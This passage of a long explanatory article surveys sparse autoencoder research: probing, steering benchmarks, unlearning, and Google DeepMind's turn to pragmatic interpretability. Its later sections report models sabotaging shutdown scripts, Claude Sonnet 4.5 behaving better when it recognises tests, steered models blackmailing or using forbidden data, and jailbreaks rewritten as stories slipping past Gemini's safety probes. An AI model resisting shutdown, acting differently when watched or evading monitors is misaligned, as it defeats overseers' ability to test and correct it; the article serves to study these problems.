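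The other case was CoLA, a widely used collection of sentences that experts have labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. One latent seemed to fire on ungrammatical text, and it often disagreed with labels that looked wrong. For example, "This hat I believe that he was wearing" is labelled grammatical. The researchers asked three language models to judge 1,000 sentences and took the majority vote as the truth. By that standard, 25% of the labels were wrong, compared with the 13% disagreement that CoLA's creators had found when they consulted native speakers. The 25% figure is uncertain, because the two researchers noted in the earlier post that the models' verdicts depended on how the question was worded.

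An ordinary linear probe again picked out many of the same doubtful sentences. The probe and the single SAE latent were about equally accurate across all the sentences, but the latent was considerably more accurate on those that CoLA had mislabelled. The probe had been trained on the faulty labels and had partly learned their errors, whereas the SAE had not been trained on the labels.

Latent labels can also mislead. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that identified places in Italy with an AUROC of 0.989, but its automatic label was "names of researchers and scientific authors". A researcher who trusted that label would have wrongly suspected a flaw.

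The simpler method therefore found the main flaw in both datasets the group tried it on, but only after they had learned where to look from SAE latents. They still saw a practical advantage in SAEs, because public websites already list the latents with their labels and example texts. An SAE probe also splits its evidence into separate latents, whereas a linear probe gives a single direction that tends to reveal only its strongest cue. Smith and colleagues add that the SAE doesn't have to come from the model under study. A team could inspect a dataset using an open model with existing SAEs, such as Gemma 2, before using that dataset to train a probe for a larger model.

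## Steering and unlearning: sparse autoencoders against prompting and fine-tuning

A probe can detect a concept by picking up any pattern that tends to accompany it. Steering is a harder test of a latent, because it works only if changing the latent changes what the model writes. Anthropic's Golden Gate Bridge demonstration suggested that latents could be used to steer a model. But a developer can also get a model to talk about a bridge by prompting it, or by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on suitable examples. In January 2025 a group based mainly at Stanford University compared SAEs with both alternatives on hundreds of concepts, and the SAEs performed far worse.

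### How steering with a latent works

The researcher first finds a latent for the concept, usually by searching the automatic labels. There are then two common ways to change the activation **x**. One is to add a fixed amount α of the latent's decoder direction **u**:

$$x' = x + \alpha\,u$$

The other is clamping, the method described earlier, which sets the latent to a chosen value *c*. The size of the change then depends on the latent's current value *f*(**x**):

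$$x' = x + (c - f(x))\,u$$

In the earlier example, clamping the "French" latent to 5 raised the last coordinate of the activation from 1.0 to 5.1. Adding 5 instead would raise it to 6.0. On a token where the latent is already at 5, clamping changes nothing, but adding 5 still moves the activation by 5.

The model computes its remaining layers from the changed activation and produces the next token. The researcher makes the same kind of change at every token. The result depends heavily on the strength of the change. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) gives the example of a latent for hair in Gemma 2 2B, used to steer continuations of "She saw a". At low strength, the model wrote about a woman in the distance and didn't mention hair. At moderate strength, it wrote about a girl in a crowd whose hair was a mess. At high strength, it only repeated the word "hair".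 Researchers therefore generate text at several strengths and keep the one that works best.

### The AxBench comparison

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) built *AXBENCH*, a benchmark for both steering and detection. They used the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, with the Gemma Scope SAEs for two layers of each. For each layer they took 500 concepts, such as "references to rental services and associated equipment" and terms related to roots in mathematics. The concepts came from Neuronpedia, a public website that lists latents with their automatic labels, so each one had a latent that should match it. The methods that learn from examples got 144 short texts per concept, half of them containing it. GPT-4o mini wrote the texts that contained the concept, and the data for each concept cost less than a cent.

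To test steering, the researchers gave the model ten ordinary instructions per concept and let it write up to 128 tokens in reply to each. They tried 14 strengths, chose the best one for each concept on five of the instructions, and measured the result on the other five. GPT-4o mini then rated each reply 0, 1 or 2 on three questions: whether the concept was present (*c*), whether the reply was related to the instruction (*i*), and whether it was fluent (*f*). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

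$$S = \frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f}$$

The score is zero if any of the three ratings is zero, so a model can't do well by ignoring the instruction and rambling about the concept.

In one published sample, the instruction was to explain natural selection, and the concept was "positive sentiments and descriptions of enjoyable experiences". The prompted model compared natural selection to an artist patiently chiselling a sculpture, then gave a sound explanation using birds' beaks as an example. It got 1 for the concept and 2 on each of the other two criteria, so its overall score was 3 / (1 + ½ + ½) = 1.5. The model steered with an SAE latent described natural selection as a successful event with enthusiastic attendees. It got 1, 1 and 2, for an overall score of 3 / (1 + 1 + ½) = 1.2.

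The table gives scores averaged over the four layers. For detection, each method had to recognise the concept in new texts, some of which used a related word in a different sense.

| Method | What it does | Steering (0 to 2) | Detection (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Puts a prompt about the concept, written by GPT-4o mini, before the instruction | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoRA | Fine-tunes a small set of extra weights | 0.615 | Not tested |
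| ReFT-r1 | Learns one direction that must both detect and steer | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference-in-means | Subtracts the average activation without the concept from the average with it | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE | Uses the latent with the concept's label | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| SAE with labelled data | Uses the latent that best detects the concept in the examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |
| Linear probe | Uses the direction of a trained probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |

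(For detection, the prompting method simply asks a language model whether the concept is present.)

Prompting steered best, and its lead grew with model size. It averaged about 0.71 on the 2B model and about 1.07 on the 9B model, while SAEs stayed near 0.16 on both. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced in the same paper, was the only activation-editing method that came close to fine-tuning.

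The detection results agree with the studies of probes, since a single latent did much worse than a linear probe. But choosing the latent with labelled data closed about 90% of the gap between SAEs and the best method, so much of the SAEs' trouble with detection came from using the wrong latent. Even with the better latent, the score of 0.917 was only slightly above the 0.914 reached by a classifier that just counted the words in each text, without using the model.

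Choosing latents this way did not improve the steering score, which went from 0.165 to 0.157. The difference between detection and steering was even clearer for linear probes, which were among the best detectors but steered worse than SAEs.

A likely reason is that the best direction for recognising a concept can differ from the one the model uses to represent it. Suppose the concept moves an activation along (1, 0) and an unrelated property, formal tone, moves it along (1, 1). A good probe has to ignore tone, so it learns the direction (1, −1), which is perpendicular to (1, 1). But adding (1, −1) to an activation adds two units of the concept and removes one unit of formal tone. Difference-in-means avoids this if formal tone is equally common in the examples with and without the concept, because the subtraction then leaves (1, 0). Jørgensen and Hansen similarly treat the SAE's encoder as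 a detector and its decoder directions as the learned features, so they expect the decoder directions to be cleaner.

Wu and colleagues' choice of steering method probably did not lower the SAEs' score. In the main test they added the decoder direction, and when they tried clamping separately, it scored only 0.088.

### Objections to the comparison

Wu and colleagues said SAEs did poorly at least partly because of the labels. GPT-3.5 Turbo or GPT-4o mini wrote most of them, and such labels tend to describe individual tokens and miss more abstract concepts. A wrong label also hurts only the SAE. If the latent labelled "rental services" actually responds to something else, the SAE steers towards the wrong topic, while the other methods learn about rental services from texts written to fit the label. Choosing latents with labelled data was meant to fix this, but it picked the latents that detect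 a concept best, and the dictionary may have contained others that would have steered better.

Another objection is that Wu and colleagues used only one latent per concept, although a large dictionary may split a concept across several latents. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that the common practice of choosing the latents with the highest statistical scores is not optimal across several tasks and steering methods. Its analysis suggests adding related latents whose directions are similar to that of a linear probe. In AxBench, difference-in-means and ReFT-r1 were also limited to one direction, but they could fit it to the concept, whereas an SAE is limited to the directions it has already learned.

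Jørgensen and Hansen add that prompting can seem an unfair baseline, since developers train chat models to follow instructions. This matters mainly when a prompt can't do the job, because someone who only wants a certain kind of output can get it by prompting. Users can get round prompts with jailbreaks, and a researcher may want to change a model's internal state without telling it anything, as when Anthropic steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 to suppress its awareness of being tested. Even in these cases, SAEs would have to compete with difference-in-means, which also beat SAEs and doesn't use prompts.

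### Choosing latents by their effect on the output

In May 2025, Arad and colleagues replied that many of the latents in AxBench could never have steered anything. They distinguished latents that mainly respond to the input from latents that mainly affect the output. One latent in layer 8 of Gemma 2 2B fires on the word "primary". When they turned it up very high, the model wrote "school school school", as though the previous word had been "primary". By contrast, another latent pushed the model towards writing "hair" but fired on tokens that were not words for hair.

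To tell the two kinds apart, Arad and colleagues first multiply a latent's decoder direction by the matrix that the model uses to turn its final activation into predictions. This gives the 20 tokens that the latent should promote most. They then run the model once on the neutral opening "In my experience," with the latent turned up, and look at whichever of the 20 tokens the model now ranks highest. If *p* is that token's probability, *r* its rank and |*V*| the number of tokens in the vocabulary, they calculate

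$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right) p$$

The output score is *P* with the latent turned up minus *P* without it. The latent for hair scored 0.81, and the one for "primary" scored 0.000005. The test takes about six seconds per latent and needs no labelled examples.

The group scored 100 random latents from every layer of both Gemma models. High output scores were rare in the first half of each model and common in the last third. Few latents promoted the same tokens they responded to, which helps explain why the best detectors in AxBench were not the best at steering. Labels based on the text that activates a latent may therefore be a poor guide to how it affects the model's output.

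Their first test of the output score was partly circular because they counted how often the 20 listed tokens appeared in steered text, which is close to what the score already measures. Their test on AxBench's concepts, which they ran on the 9B model, avoids this problem because they gave the judge the concept's label and not the list of tokens.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting, original test | 1.075 | 1.072 |
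| LoRA, original test | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1, original test | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| SAE, original test | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, new test, all latents | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, new test, output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

Arad and colleagues concluded that well-chosen latents are about as good as methods that learn from labelled examples, but the last two rows are not directly comparable with the others. At layer 31, three quarters of the improvement over the original SAE score appeared before the group removed any latents, so that part must come from differences between the two tests. They used Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the judge, took some of their instructions from other collections, and generated text with less randomness.

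They also averaged the ratings over the five test replies before taking the harmonic mean, which can raise the score considerably. Suppose one reply gets 2 for the concept, 0 for the instruction and 2 for fluency, and another gets 0, 2 and 2. Each reply scores zero, so the average score is zero. If the ratings are averaged first, they become 1, 1 and 2, and the score is 1.2. Nobody tested LoRA or prompting under the new conditions, which might have raised their scores too.

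The filter raised the score from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20 under the same conditions, but it did so by dropping every concept whose latent failed the test, while the scores for the other methods cover all 500 concepts. A developer can use the output score to identify a latent that won't work, but still needs another way to steer toward that concept.

Even a latent that affects the output may need very strong steering. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) found that 2.7% of latents at layer 20 of a 9B model did not respond at any strength tested, compared with 46% at layer 36. This complicates the advice to look for steering latents in later layers.

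### Choosing latents with better labels

In May 2026, Jørgensen and Hansen replaced the automatic labels with labels written by people. They used posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, including cooking, law and physics, where users tag each post with its topics. For each latent and tag, they measured how well the share of a post's tokens on which the latent fired predicted whether the post had the tag. They ignored tags with fewer than 50 posts and latents with very low output scores, and kept the 50 best matches.

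They then clamped these latents at layers 17 and 32 to steer Gemma 2 9B. On several forums, the scores roughly matched the LoRA score from AxBench but were still below prompting. The latents came close to prompting on the concept rating alone, so most of the remaining gap came from what steering did to the rest of the reply. For example, when the researchers turned up the latent for China and asked for places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, the model wrote a guide to Beijing. The judge gave it 2 for the concept but 0 for the instruction, so the overall score was 0. The latent for alcohol worked better. The model correctly translated "good evening" into French, added a warning about excessive drinking, and scored 1.5.

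The comparison with LoRA is uneven because LoRA was tested on different topics. Jørgensen and Hansen took its score from the AxBench paper instead of running it again. AxBench used a random sample of labels, many of them long and technical, such as one about data types, function definitions and variable declarations in C and C++. Jørgensen and Hansen tested simple topics like dinosaurs and baseball, and only those for which they had found a well-matched latent. Prompting scored higher on their topics than on AxBench's, which they think may be because the model understands simpler labels better. LoRA might also have scored higher on their topics.

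The choice of steering strength doesn't explain the improvement. Jørgensen and Hansen chose a strength for each latent, and Wu and colleagues had also chosen one for each concept in AxBench, although Jørgensen and Hansen write that AxBench used a single strength for all latents. The main difference is that Jørgensen and Hansen generated 20 replies at each strength instead of 10, which makes the choice more reliable.

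They also ran a fairer comparison within their own setup, steering with 100 random latents and using the latents' Neuronpedia labels. The results were about as poor as in AxBench. Latents chosen by their method did better than random ones even when both sets kept their Neuronpedia labels, so the method finds better latents for steering as well as more accurate labels. Leaving out the output score made only a modest difference, which suggests that, with good labels, the score matters less than Arad and colleagues thought.

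Some uncertainty comes from the judge. Jørgensen and Hansen found that it gave a concept score of 0 to some replies that clearly contained the concept, including one in which the latent for Spain made the model write a comment in Spanish. In a small trial, Danish students gave somewhat higher ratings than the judge, but there was no clear sign that the judge favoured one method over another. The result may also depend on the model, because the researchers could not steer Llama 3.1 8B well.

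Both replies show that AxBench's average understates what a good latent can do. But neither found that SAEs steer better than prompting, or tested them on a full list of concepts chosen without regard to which latents work. Jørgensen and Hansen call steering with latents "controlled damage" to the model. They see it as more useful in research than in products because it can confirm that a latent's label is right.

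### Removing dangerous knowledge

Unlearning means removing knowledge from a trained model, such as how to make biological weapons, while leaving its other abilities intact. SAEs seemed well suited to this because a researcher could find the latents for the dangerous subject and switch them off. The researcher would also know what the intervention had changed, which is hard to tell after fine-tuning.

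Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) tried this on two small Gemma models in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*. They used 1,273 multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology and counted only those that a model answered correctly in all 24 orders of the four options, which makes lucky guesses unlikely. The older model, Gemma 2B, answered 172 questions correctly in every order.

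One question was about antibiotic resistance in captive bats, and a latent for evolution and adaptation fired strongly on the correct answer. With this latent set to zero, the model still gave the correct answer a probability above 0.99. The researchers then set the latent to a negative value wherever it fired. Between −10 and −20, the model switched to a wrong answer and became just as confident in it. This worked for 19 of the 24 orders of the answer choices. Setting a latent to zero may have no effect because the model can still get the same information from other latents or from the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct.

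It is debatable whether a model that confidently gives a wrong answer has forgotten the right one. Farrell and colleagues tested whether the SAE merely detects the subject and any large push to the activation then disrupts the model. They kept the same latents as detectors but pushed the activation in random directions. Random directions removed much less knowledge on Gemma 2 2B, so the latents' own directions mattered there, but random directions worked just as well on the older model.

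The researchers compared unlearning with SAEs to RMU, which fine-tunes a model to distort its activations on hazardous text while keeping them the same on ordinary text. On Gemma 2 2B, intervening on 10 to 20 SAE latents removed about as much knowledge as RMU. It did more damage than RMU to the model's answers on unrelated subjects such as history and geography, but less to its predictions of ordinary web text. The researchers concluded that either SAEs or the techniques for intervening on them would have to improve a great deal to compete with fine-tuning.

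RMU partly taught the model to answer A, which it picked on 62% of questions after fine-tuning, up from 25%. The questions are an imperfect measure of knowledge for either method, because the older model got 39 of its 172 right in every answer order without seeing the question. The SAE method changes only the activations, so anyone who has the model's weights can undo it by leaving out the intervention. It could at most protect a model that people use through a company's servers.

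*Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025), a later paper, defends the approach. Conditional clamping changes a latent only when a condition holds. Farrell and colleagues had already used a simple form of it by changing latents only where those latents fired.

### Preventing regular expressions in code

The best-known success came from a much narrower task, in a study that Karvonen, Pai, Wang and Keigwin published for the research company Tilde in December 2024. A software company was using a language model to write fuzz tests, which feed unusual inputs to a program to find faults. The company wanted tests without regular expressions, which are compact patterns for searching text, but the model kept using them.

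Marks writes in *Sam Marks's Shortform* that the company had already tried and given up on better prompts and on asking a second model to rewrite the code. Karvonen and colleagues used SAE latents to detect when the model was using a regular expression and to steer it away. They compared this with steering along directions from linear probes, which they trained on data put together for the purpose. Wu and colleagues describe the result as Pareto-optimal, meaning that no competing method could beat it on one of the study's measures without doing worse on another. Marks thought that, if the result held up, it was the first known use of SAEs on a problem that researchers had not set up themselves.

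Several things about the task favoured SAEs. Prompting, the strongest method in AxBench, had already failed. There were few labelled examples to train other methods on. A regular expression has a recognisable form, unlike an abstract concept such as harmful intent, and the aim was to suppress something rather than work an unrelated topic into every reply. The researchers could therefore intervene only when the latent fired.

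Tilde Research also trained its SAEs specifically for the job, whereas AxBench used general-purpose ones. The accompanying page, *sieve coding*, describes training them on a billion tokens of Python code and programming instructions, using activations from layers 8, 10 and 12 of Llama 3.1 8B. This took only about nine hours on an A100, a chip common in AI research.

The software company had not put the method into production when the researchers discussed the study online. An ordinary program might also have solved the problem by checking the model's output for regular expressions every hundred tokens or so. When it found one, it could go back, insert a comment with an instruction not to use them, and let the model continue.

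## Google DeepMind's case for setting sparse autoencoders aside

By March 2025, SAEs had performed worse than simpler methods at detecting concepts, steering and unlearning. Removing regular expressions from code was one of the few tasks on which they had clearly done better. Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which had spent much of 2024 building SAEs and had produced some of this evidence, then stopped most of its research on them. By the end of 2025, the team had developed its reasons into a general view of how to do interpretability.

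### The argument of March 2025

Smith and colleagues could not check directly whether SAEs were finding a model's true features, because nobody has a list of those features. Instead, they asked what people could do with an SAE. They reasoned that if SAEs will one day help researchers understand deception in powerful models, SAEs should already let people do something that was difficult before.

The Google DeepMind team looked for a task that they could measure objectively, that people outside interpretability cared about, and on which sparse autoencoders (SAEs) seemed likely to have an advantage. They would have been encouraged even if an SAE had only come close to the baseline, as long as it worked in a clearly different way. Detecting harmful intent met their conditions, but SAE probes did worse at it than linear probes.

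Smith and colleagues found this disheartening but would not have changed course over it alone, because nobody knew which tasks suited SAEs best and this one might have been a poor choice. They were persuaded by their result together with those of Kantamneni and colleagues on classification, Farrell and colleagues on unlearning, and Wu and colleagues on steering. They wrote that if SAEs were a big step forward, "it should not be so hard to find compelling scenarios where they beat baselines".

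Several weak results can add up to stronger evidence. Suppose, for illustration, that SAEs would beat the baselines on half of all reasonable tasks if they were a major advance, and on one task in ten if they were not. A single loss then has a probability of 0.5 if SAEs are a major advance and 0.9 if they are not, so it shifts the odds against a major advance by a factor of only 1.8. Four independent losses shift them by 1.8⁴, or about 10.

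The results were not fully independent. Rajamanoharan and Nanda had worked on both studies of probes, and Arthur Conmy of the DeepMind team co-wrote the unlearning study. All four groups worked mainly with Gemma models, and at least three used Gemma Scope SAEs, so a defect in those SAEs could have caused several of the negative results.

The team thought most successes with SAEs came from niche or contrived settings, and that a concept as simple as "this is a regular expression" is probably easy for an SAE to capture. It did see some promise in using SAEs for unlearning in image-generating models, auditing models, and suggesting hypotheses about labelled text. But it also pointed to their known faults, such as latents that often fail to activate when their concept is present. It expected transcoders and other relatives of SAEs to have similar limits, and doubted that any of them would transform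 the field soon, if ever.

Smith and colleagues never established why the SAE probes had missed harmful intent. They thought the cause made little difference to their decision, because a linear probe had found a useful direction that the SAE had not.

### What the team decided

The team stopped prioritising fundamental SAE research, meaning work on understanding and improving SAEs themselves. It said this was its decision for the moment, and it kept SAEs as a tool for other projects. It denied that SAEs were useless or that everyone should stop working on them. It speculated that the rest of the field had invested too much in SAEs, because investment on that scale had made most sense when they seemed likely to transform everything else in interpretability.

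Smith and colleagues said they could not tell which faults of SAEs were fundamental and which could be fixed. They advised researchers who stayed with SAEs to stop competing over reconstruction at a given sparsity and instead pick one known fault, find its cause, change the SAE to address it and check that the fault had shrunk. Their example was the Matryoshka SAE, a fairly small change to the training loss that seemed to help with several faults. They also suggested looking for ways to train SAEs with much less compute, since a researcher who no longer expects an SAE to find the model's true concepts might accept somewhat worse latents in exchange.

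The team said it might return to SAE research if it found an important and tractable direction, or if others made significant progress on the core problems. Meanwhile, it planned to work on model diffing, which means finding out what changed between two versions of a model. It also planned to interpret model organisms of deception, which are models that researchers train to deceive so that they can study a case where they know the answer, and to work on reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer.

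Constantin Venhoff and Ivan Arcuschin, whom the team supervised, applied model diffing to reasoning models. They took text written by a reasoning model and measured, token by token, how far its predictions differed from those of the base model it was trained from. The large differences were concentrated at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the model goes back over its work. When the researchers gave the base model the text up to and including "Wait", it continued reasonably well. They suspected that the base model could already backtrack and that the reasoning model had learned in training when to do it. To test this, they generated text with the base model, using the reasoning model only to determine when to backtrack and a steering vector to make the base model do it. The combination recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance.

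### A general programme

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, is the fullest statement of the team's new position. The team had given up trying to completely reverse-engineer neural networks and now wanted to make as much progress as possible on preparing for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people. It accepted that much of this work would not be mechanistic interpretability in the usual sense. Nanda had already told Robert Wiblin, in an interview recorded in July, that he had moved from expecting a "low chance of incredibly big deal" to a "high chance of medium big deal".

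The programme relies on what the team calls proxy tasks. Suppose researchers want to stop future models from behaving differently during tests. They can't experiment on models that don't exist yet, so they take a current model with the same problem and try to suppress the behaviour there. The team considers a proxy task good if success on it would convince the researchers that they had got closer to the larger goal. A lie detector that catches only explicit statements such as "I should lie now" could get a perfect score on a benchmark and still miss strategic deception.

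Google DeepMind judged its own SAE research harshly by this standard. The team had hoped for a way to turn any activation into something interpretable. In the six months after *Towards Monosemanticity*, the team learned that SAEs still worked on much larger models, and researchers found designs with lower reconstruction error. But nobody knew how to interpret a lower but nonzero error, or how low it had to be for an SAE to be useful. The team concluded that it would have progressed much faster with proxy tasks. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk that month, Nanda (2025) likewise said he had not learned much in the first half of 2024.

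This is the team's judgement in hindsight, and it cannot be tested. Some of the work the team regrets also made the later tests possible, since the probing and steering studies depended on the Gemma Scope SAEs. But those tests soon showed whether sparse SAE probes generalise better to unfamiliar data, which reconstruction scores could not show.

In December, the team was more specific about SAEs than it had been in March. It now called them a powerful tool for discovering things nobody had thought to look for, but recommended building and using a dataset for concepts that researchers could already name. Applying the same reasoning to future projects, it still liked the idea of using SAEs to find evidence that a model was scheming, but did not consider lower reconstruction error a good goal. It also thought a researcher could more easily have a large effect by studying reasoning models, because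 far fewer people had done so.

Its other main rule is to try simple methods first. Researchers should start with prompting, steering, probes and reading the chain of thought, and develop something more complicated only when these fail. What counts as simple depends on what a researcher already has. Someone with trained cross-layer transcoders, for example, should treat attribution graphs built with them as a standard tool.

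The team allows curiosity-driven research but aims to explore for only about two weeks before looking for an objective test of what it has found. It sets this limit partly because it considers AGI within two to five years likely enough to favour work that produces useful results by then. It wants ambitious reverse-engineering to continue as one bet among several, judged by its practical results. Several outside researchers have objected to this emphasis on foreseeable benefits.

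### Steering Claude Sonnet 4.5

The team's leading example came from Anthropic, where a group led by Jack Lindsey helped check Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. Anthropic's alignment tests put a model in situations that tempt it to misbehave, such as a chance to blackmail someone. According to Google DeepMind, the rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly dropped to 0%. Sonnet 4.5 had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well when it recognised one, so the tests no longer showed how it would behave elsewhere.

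Lindsey's group responded with a steering vector made from a single pair of contrasting prompts. Nanda gives the example of "you're in a test" and "you are talking to a real user". The method is difference-in-means with one example on each side. When the group subtracted the vector from Claude's activations, the measured rate of misalignment rose to about 8%.

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes related experiments in which researchers suppressed individual latents, including one labeled "Fake or suspicious content". In one scenario, Claude had to train a content-moderation model, and a competition with other models gave it a reason to use private data marked "Do Not Use". Claude normally refused, but when researchers suppressed the latent, it used the data and wrote that it was violating the policy.

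These results don't show that Claude was worse than it appeared. In all of Anthropic's experiments, Sonnet 4.5's behaviour was no more concerning than that of Claude Sonnet 4 or Claude Opus 4.1, and Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* makes the same point. Anthropic suggests that recognising a test might simply remind the model of its ethical principles. Without steering, the latents also explained little of the model's behaviour, and were only slightly better than chance at predicting which of 1,000 responses from an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 were misaligned. Google DeepMind acknowledges that in any such experiment, the steering itself may cause the bad behaviour.

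Google DeepMind stresses that SAEs did not beat the simple vector, although researchers had developed them partly to find cleaner directions for concepts like this one. Nanda went further and called the whole ambitious approach basically useless here, which is too strong for what Anthropic reported. *Tim Hua's Shortform* points out that Anthropic steered with SAE latents as well as contrasting prompts. Its researchers had also looked for latents that became more active during training on prompts designed to tempt the model, and the one for fake content was among them. SAEs helped them discover what had changed, and the DeepMind team still recommends SAEs for that kind of discovery. Once they knew the concept, a pair of prompts was enough to suppress it.

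The example fits the advice about proxy tasks less well. Google DeepMind itself says the work began when someone at Anthropic tried steering the model towards thinking it was in real use, to see what would happen, and found that it blackmailed more. Lindsey thinks objective tasks are useful for confirming a finding but not very helpful during the research, and he worries about focusing on them too much. The DeepMind team thinks his group can work this way because it has good judgement and early access to new models, but that most researchers need stricter rules.

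### Why models resisted shutdown

The Google DeepMind team followed its own advice in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity*, a 2025 study of an experiment by Palisade Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour. Palisade gave models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that the machine would shut down. Some models sabotaged the shutdown script, which looked like an attempt at self-preservation.

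The DeepMind team built a similar environment for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model used a command to fetch each problem and had to submit all its answers at the end. The third time it used the command, a message warned that the next use would shut it down. A shutdown would prevent it from submitting its answers. The team counted a run as compliant only if the model immediately used the command again. A model that looked through files before complying counted as a failure, whereas Palisade had counted only successful sabotage.

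Rajamanoharan read the chain of thought in the failed runs. Gemini wrote that it had to finish its task or at least save its progress. In a third of the failures, it wrote that the shutdown message might be part of the challenge. This suggested that Gemini was trying to reconcile two conflicting instructions, so the team changed the instructions and ran each version 1,000 times.

| Instructions | Runs in which Gemini complied |
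|---|---|
| No advance warning of a shutdown | 7% |
| Warning that a shutdown message may come and that the model must comply | 84% |
| Statement that allowing shutdown takes priority over every other instruction | 100% |
| The same, but the model will also be wiped and replaced by a newer one | 100% |
| Shutdown only after the model has submitted its answers | 100% |

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied under the last three conditions, in 500 runs of each. Google DeepMind concluded that unclear instructions explained the behaviour better than a drive to survive, though it did not rule out a mild preference for survival. It also warned that its wording might not work in other environments. Palisade's own clarified instructions had reduced the resistance but not eliminated it, and the DeepMind team got the same result with them. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier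 LLMs* (2026), which covers more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models, also found that compliance depended on the wording and position of the instructions.

A commenter on the post objected that the model's reasoning was exactly what safety researchers fear. Being switched off gets in the way of almost any goal, so a capable model has a reason to resist it in many situations. An explicit instruction prevents that resistance only where someone has thought to give one. The objection is about how reassuring the result is, and it leaves the team's account of the immediate cause largely unchanged.

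Nanda told Wiblin that the outcome was "slightly embarrassing" for elaborate interpretability methods. The team never tried those methods, because applying them to a model of Gemini's size takes a lot of resources and the team already had an explanation. The study therefore shows that the team didn't need SAEs for this problem, but not how well SAEs would have worked on it.

Reading the chain of thought can also mislead. Nanda described models that gave contradictory answers when someone reversed the order of a question about the atomic numbers of magnesium and aluminium. Each time, the written reasoning supported the answer without mentioning that the order had influenced it. In the shutdown study, the team also had evidence that changing the instructions changed the behaviour.

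### Probes for monitoring Gemini

The March post had suggested that AI companies could use linear probes as monitors that need little compute. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's attempt to do this. Joshua Engels had also worked on the study with 113 datasets, and the new paper uses that study's attention probe as one of its baselines.

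The probes had to detect requests for help with cyberattacks among the prompts sent to Gemini 2.5 Flash. This is difficult because harmless requests can look similar, such as when a programmer asks Gemini to check code for vulnerabilities. A company can have a second language model judge every prompt, but that may double its costs. A probe adds very little to those costs because it uses activations the model has already computed.

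Long prompts caused the most trouble. Suppose an attack takes up 100 tokens of a million-token prompt, and the probe gives each of those tokens a score of 5 and every other token a score of −1. The average is about −0.999, so a probe that averages over the prompt would call it harmless. A probe that takes the highest score would catch the attack, but a harmless prompt of the same length has a million chances to set it off by mistake. Kramár and colleagues settled on a compromise that averages over ten tokens at a time and takes the highest of these averages. In simplified form, with a single attention head,

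$$\text{score} = \max_t \frac{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} a_j v_j}{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} a_j}$$

where *v* is a token's score and *a* its attention weight. They trained this probe only on short prompts. The table compares it with other methods.

| Classifier | Harmless long prompts flagged | Long attacks missed | Known jailbreaks missed | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.7% | 6.06% | 8.74% | 2.04% |
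| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2% | 13.42% | 10.64% | 2.21% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 1.17% | 1.34% | 3.33% | 2.38% |
| The chosen probe | 1.23% | 3.03% | 2.41% | 2.64% |
| Attention probe trained on short prompts | 0.0% | 87.88% | 2.40% | 3.53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.2% | 55.41% | 10.64% | 3.71% |
| Linear probe, averaged over the prompt | 0.5% | 99.13% | 70.48% | 6.18% |

The weighted error also covers short prompts and conversations. It counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, because almost all real prompts are harmless.

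By this measure, the chosen probe came close to the two larger Gemini models at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. In one passage, the researchers write that a variant of the probe outperformed every language model tested, but the variant's weighted error was 2.50%, higher than that of Flash or Pro. An attention probe trained on long prompts did slightly better than the chosen probe but cost 22 times as much to train. The researchers also searched for better probes with AlphaEvolve, a Google system that uses a language model to improve programs step by step. It tried about 2,500 designs and arrived at solutions similar to theirs.

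The best results came from using a probe to classify the clear cases and a language model to classify the uncertain ones. Sending 8% of prompts to Flash gave a lower error than either method alone. Such a combination could also beat Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the margins of error were wide and often overlapped.

Kramár and colleagues write that these findings informed the probes Google has since deployed in Gemini. They do not claim to have solved jailbreaks. When Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote attacks as stories, the chosen probe missed 42% of them and Flash missed 21%. Attackers who adapt to the defence remain a serious threat to both.

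The results also qualify the team's earlier enthusiasm for linear probes. In 2025, a linear probe had detected harmful intent almost perfectly, even on new jailbreaks. In the later tests, a linear probe averaged over the prompt missed most known jailbreaks and nearly every long attack. The averaging caused much of the trouble with long attacks. Another linear probe, which used the highest value of a running average, missed only 1.73% of them, but it flagged 13.55% of the harmless long prompts. After the simple method failed, the team built something more complicated, as its programme recommends.

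The paper did not include SAE probes in its comparison and mentions SAEs only in its review of earlier work, as one of several ways researchers have tried to improve probes. Detecting cyberattacks would have been a better test of SAE probes than detecting harmful intent was, because the simple probes left far more room for improvement on cyberattacks.

### Why the team released Gemma Scope 2

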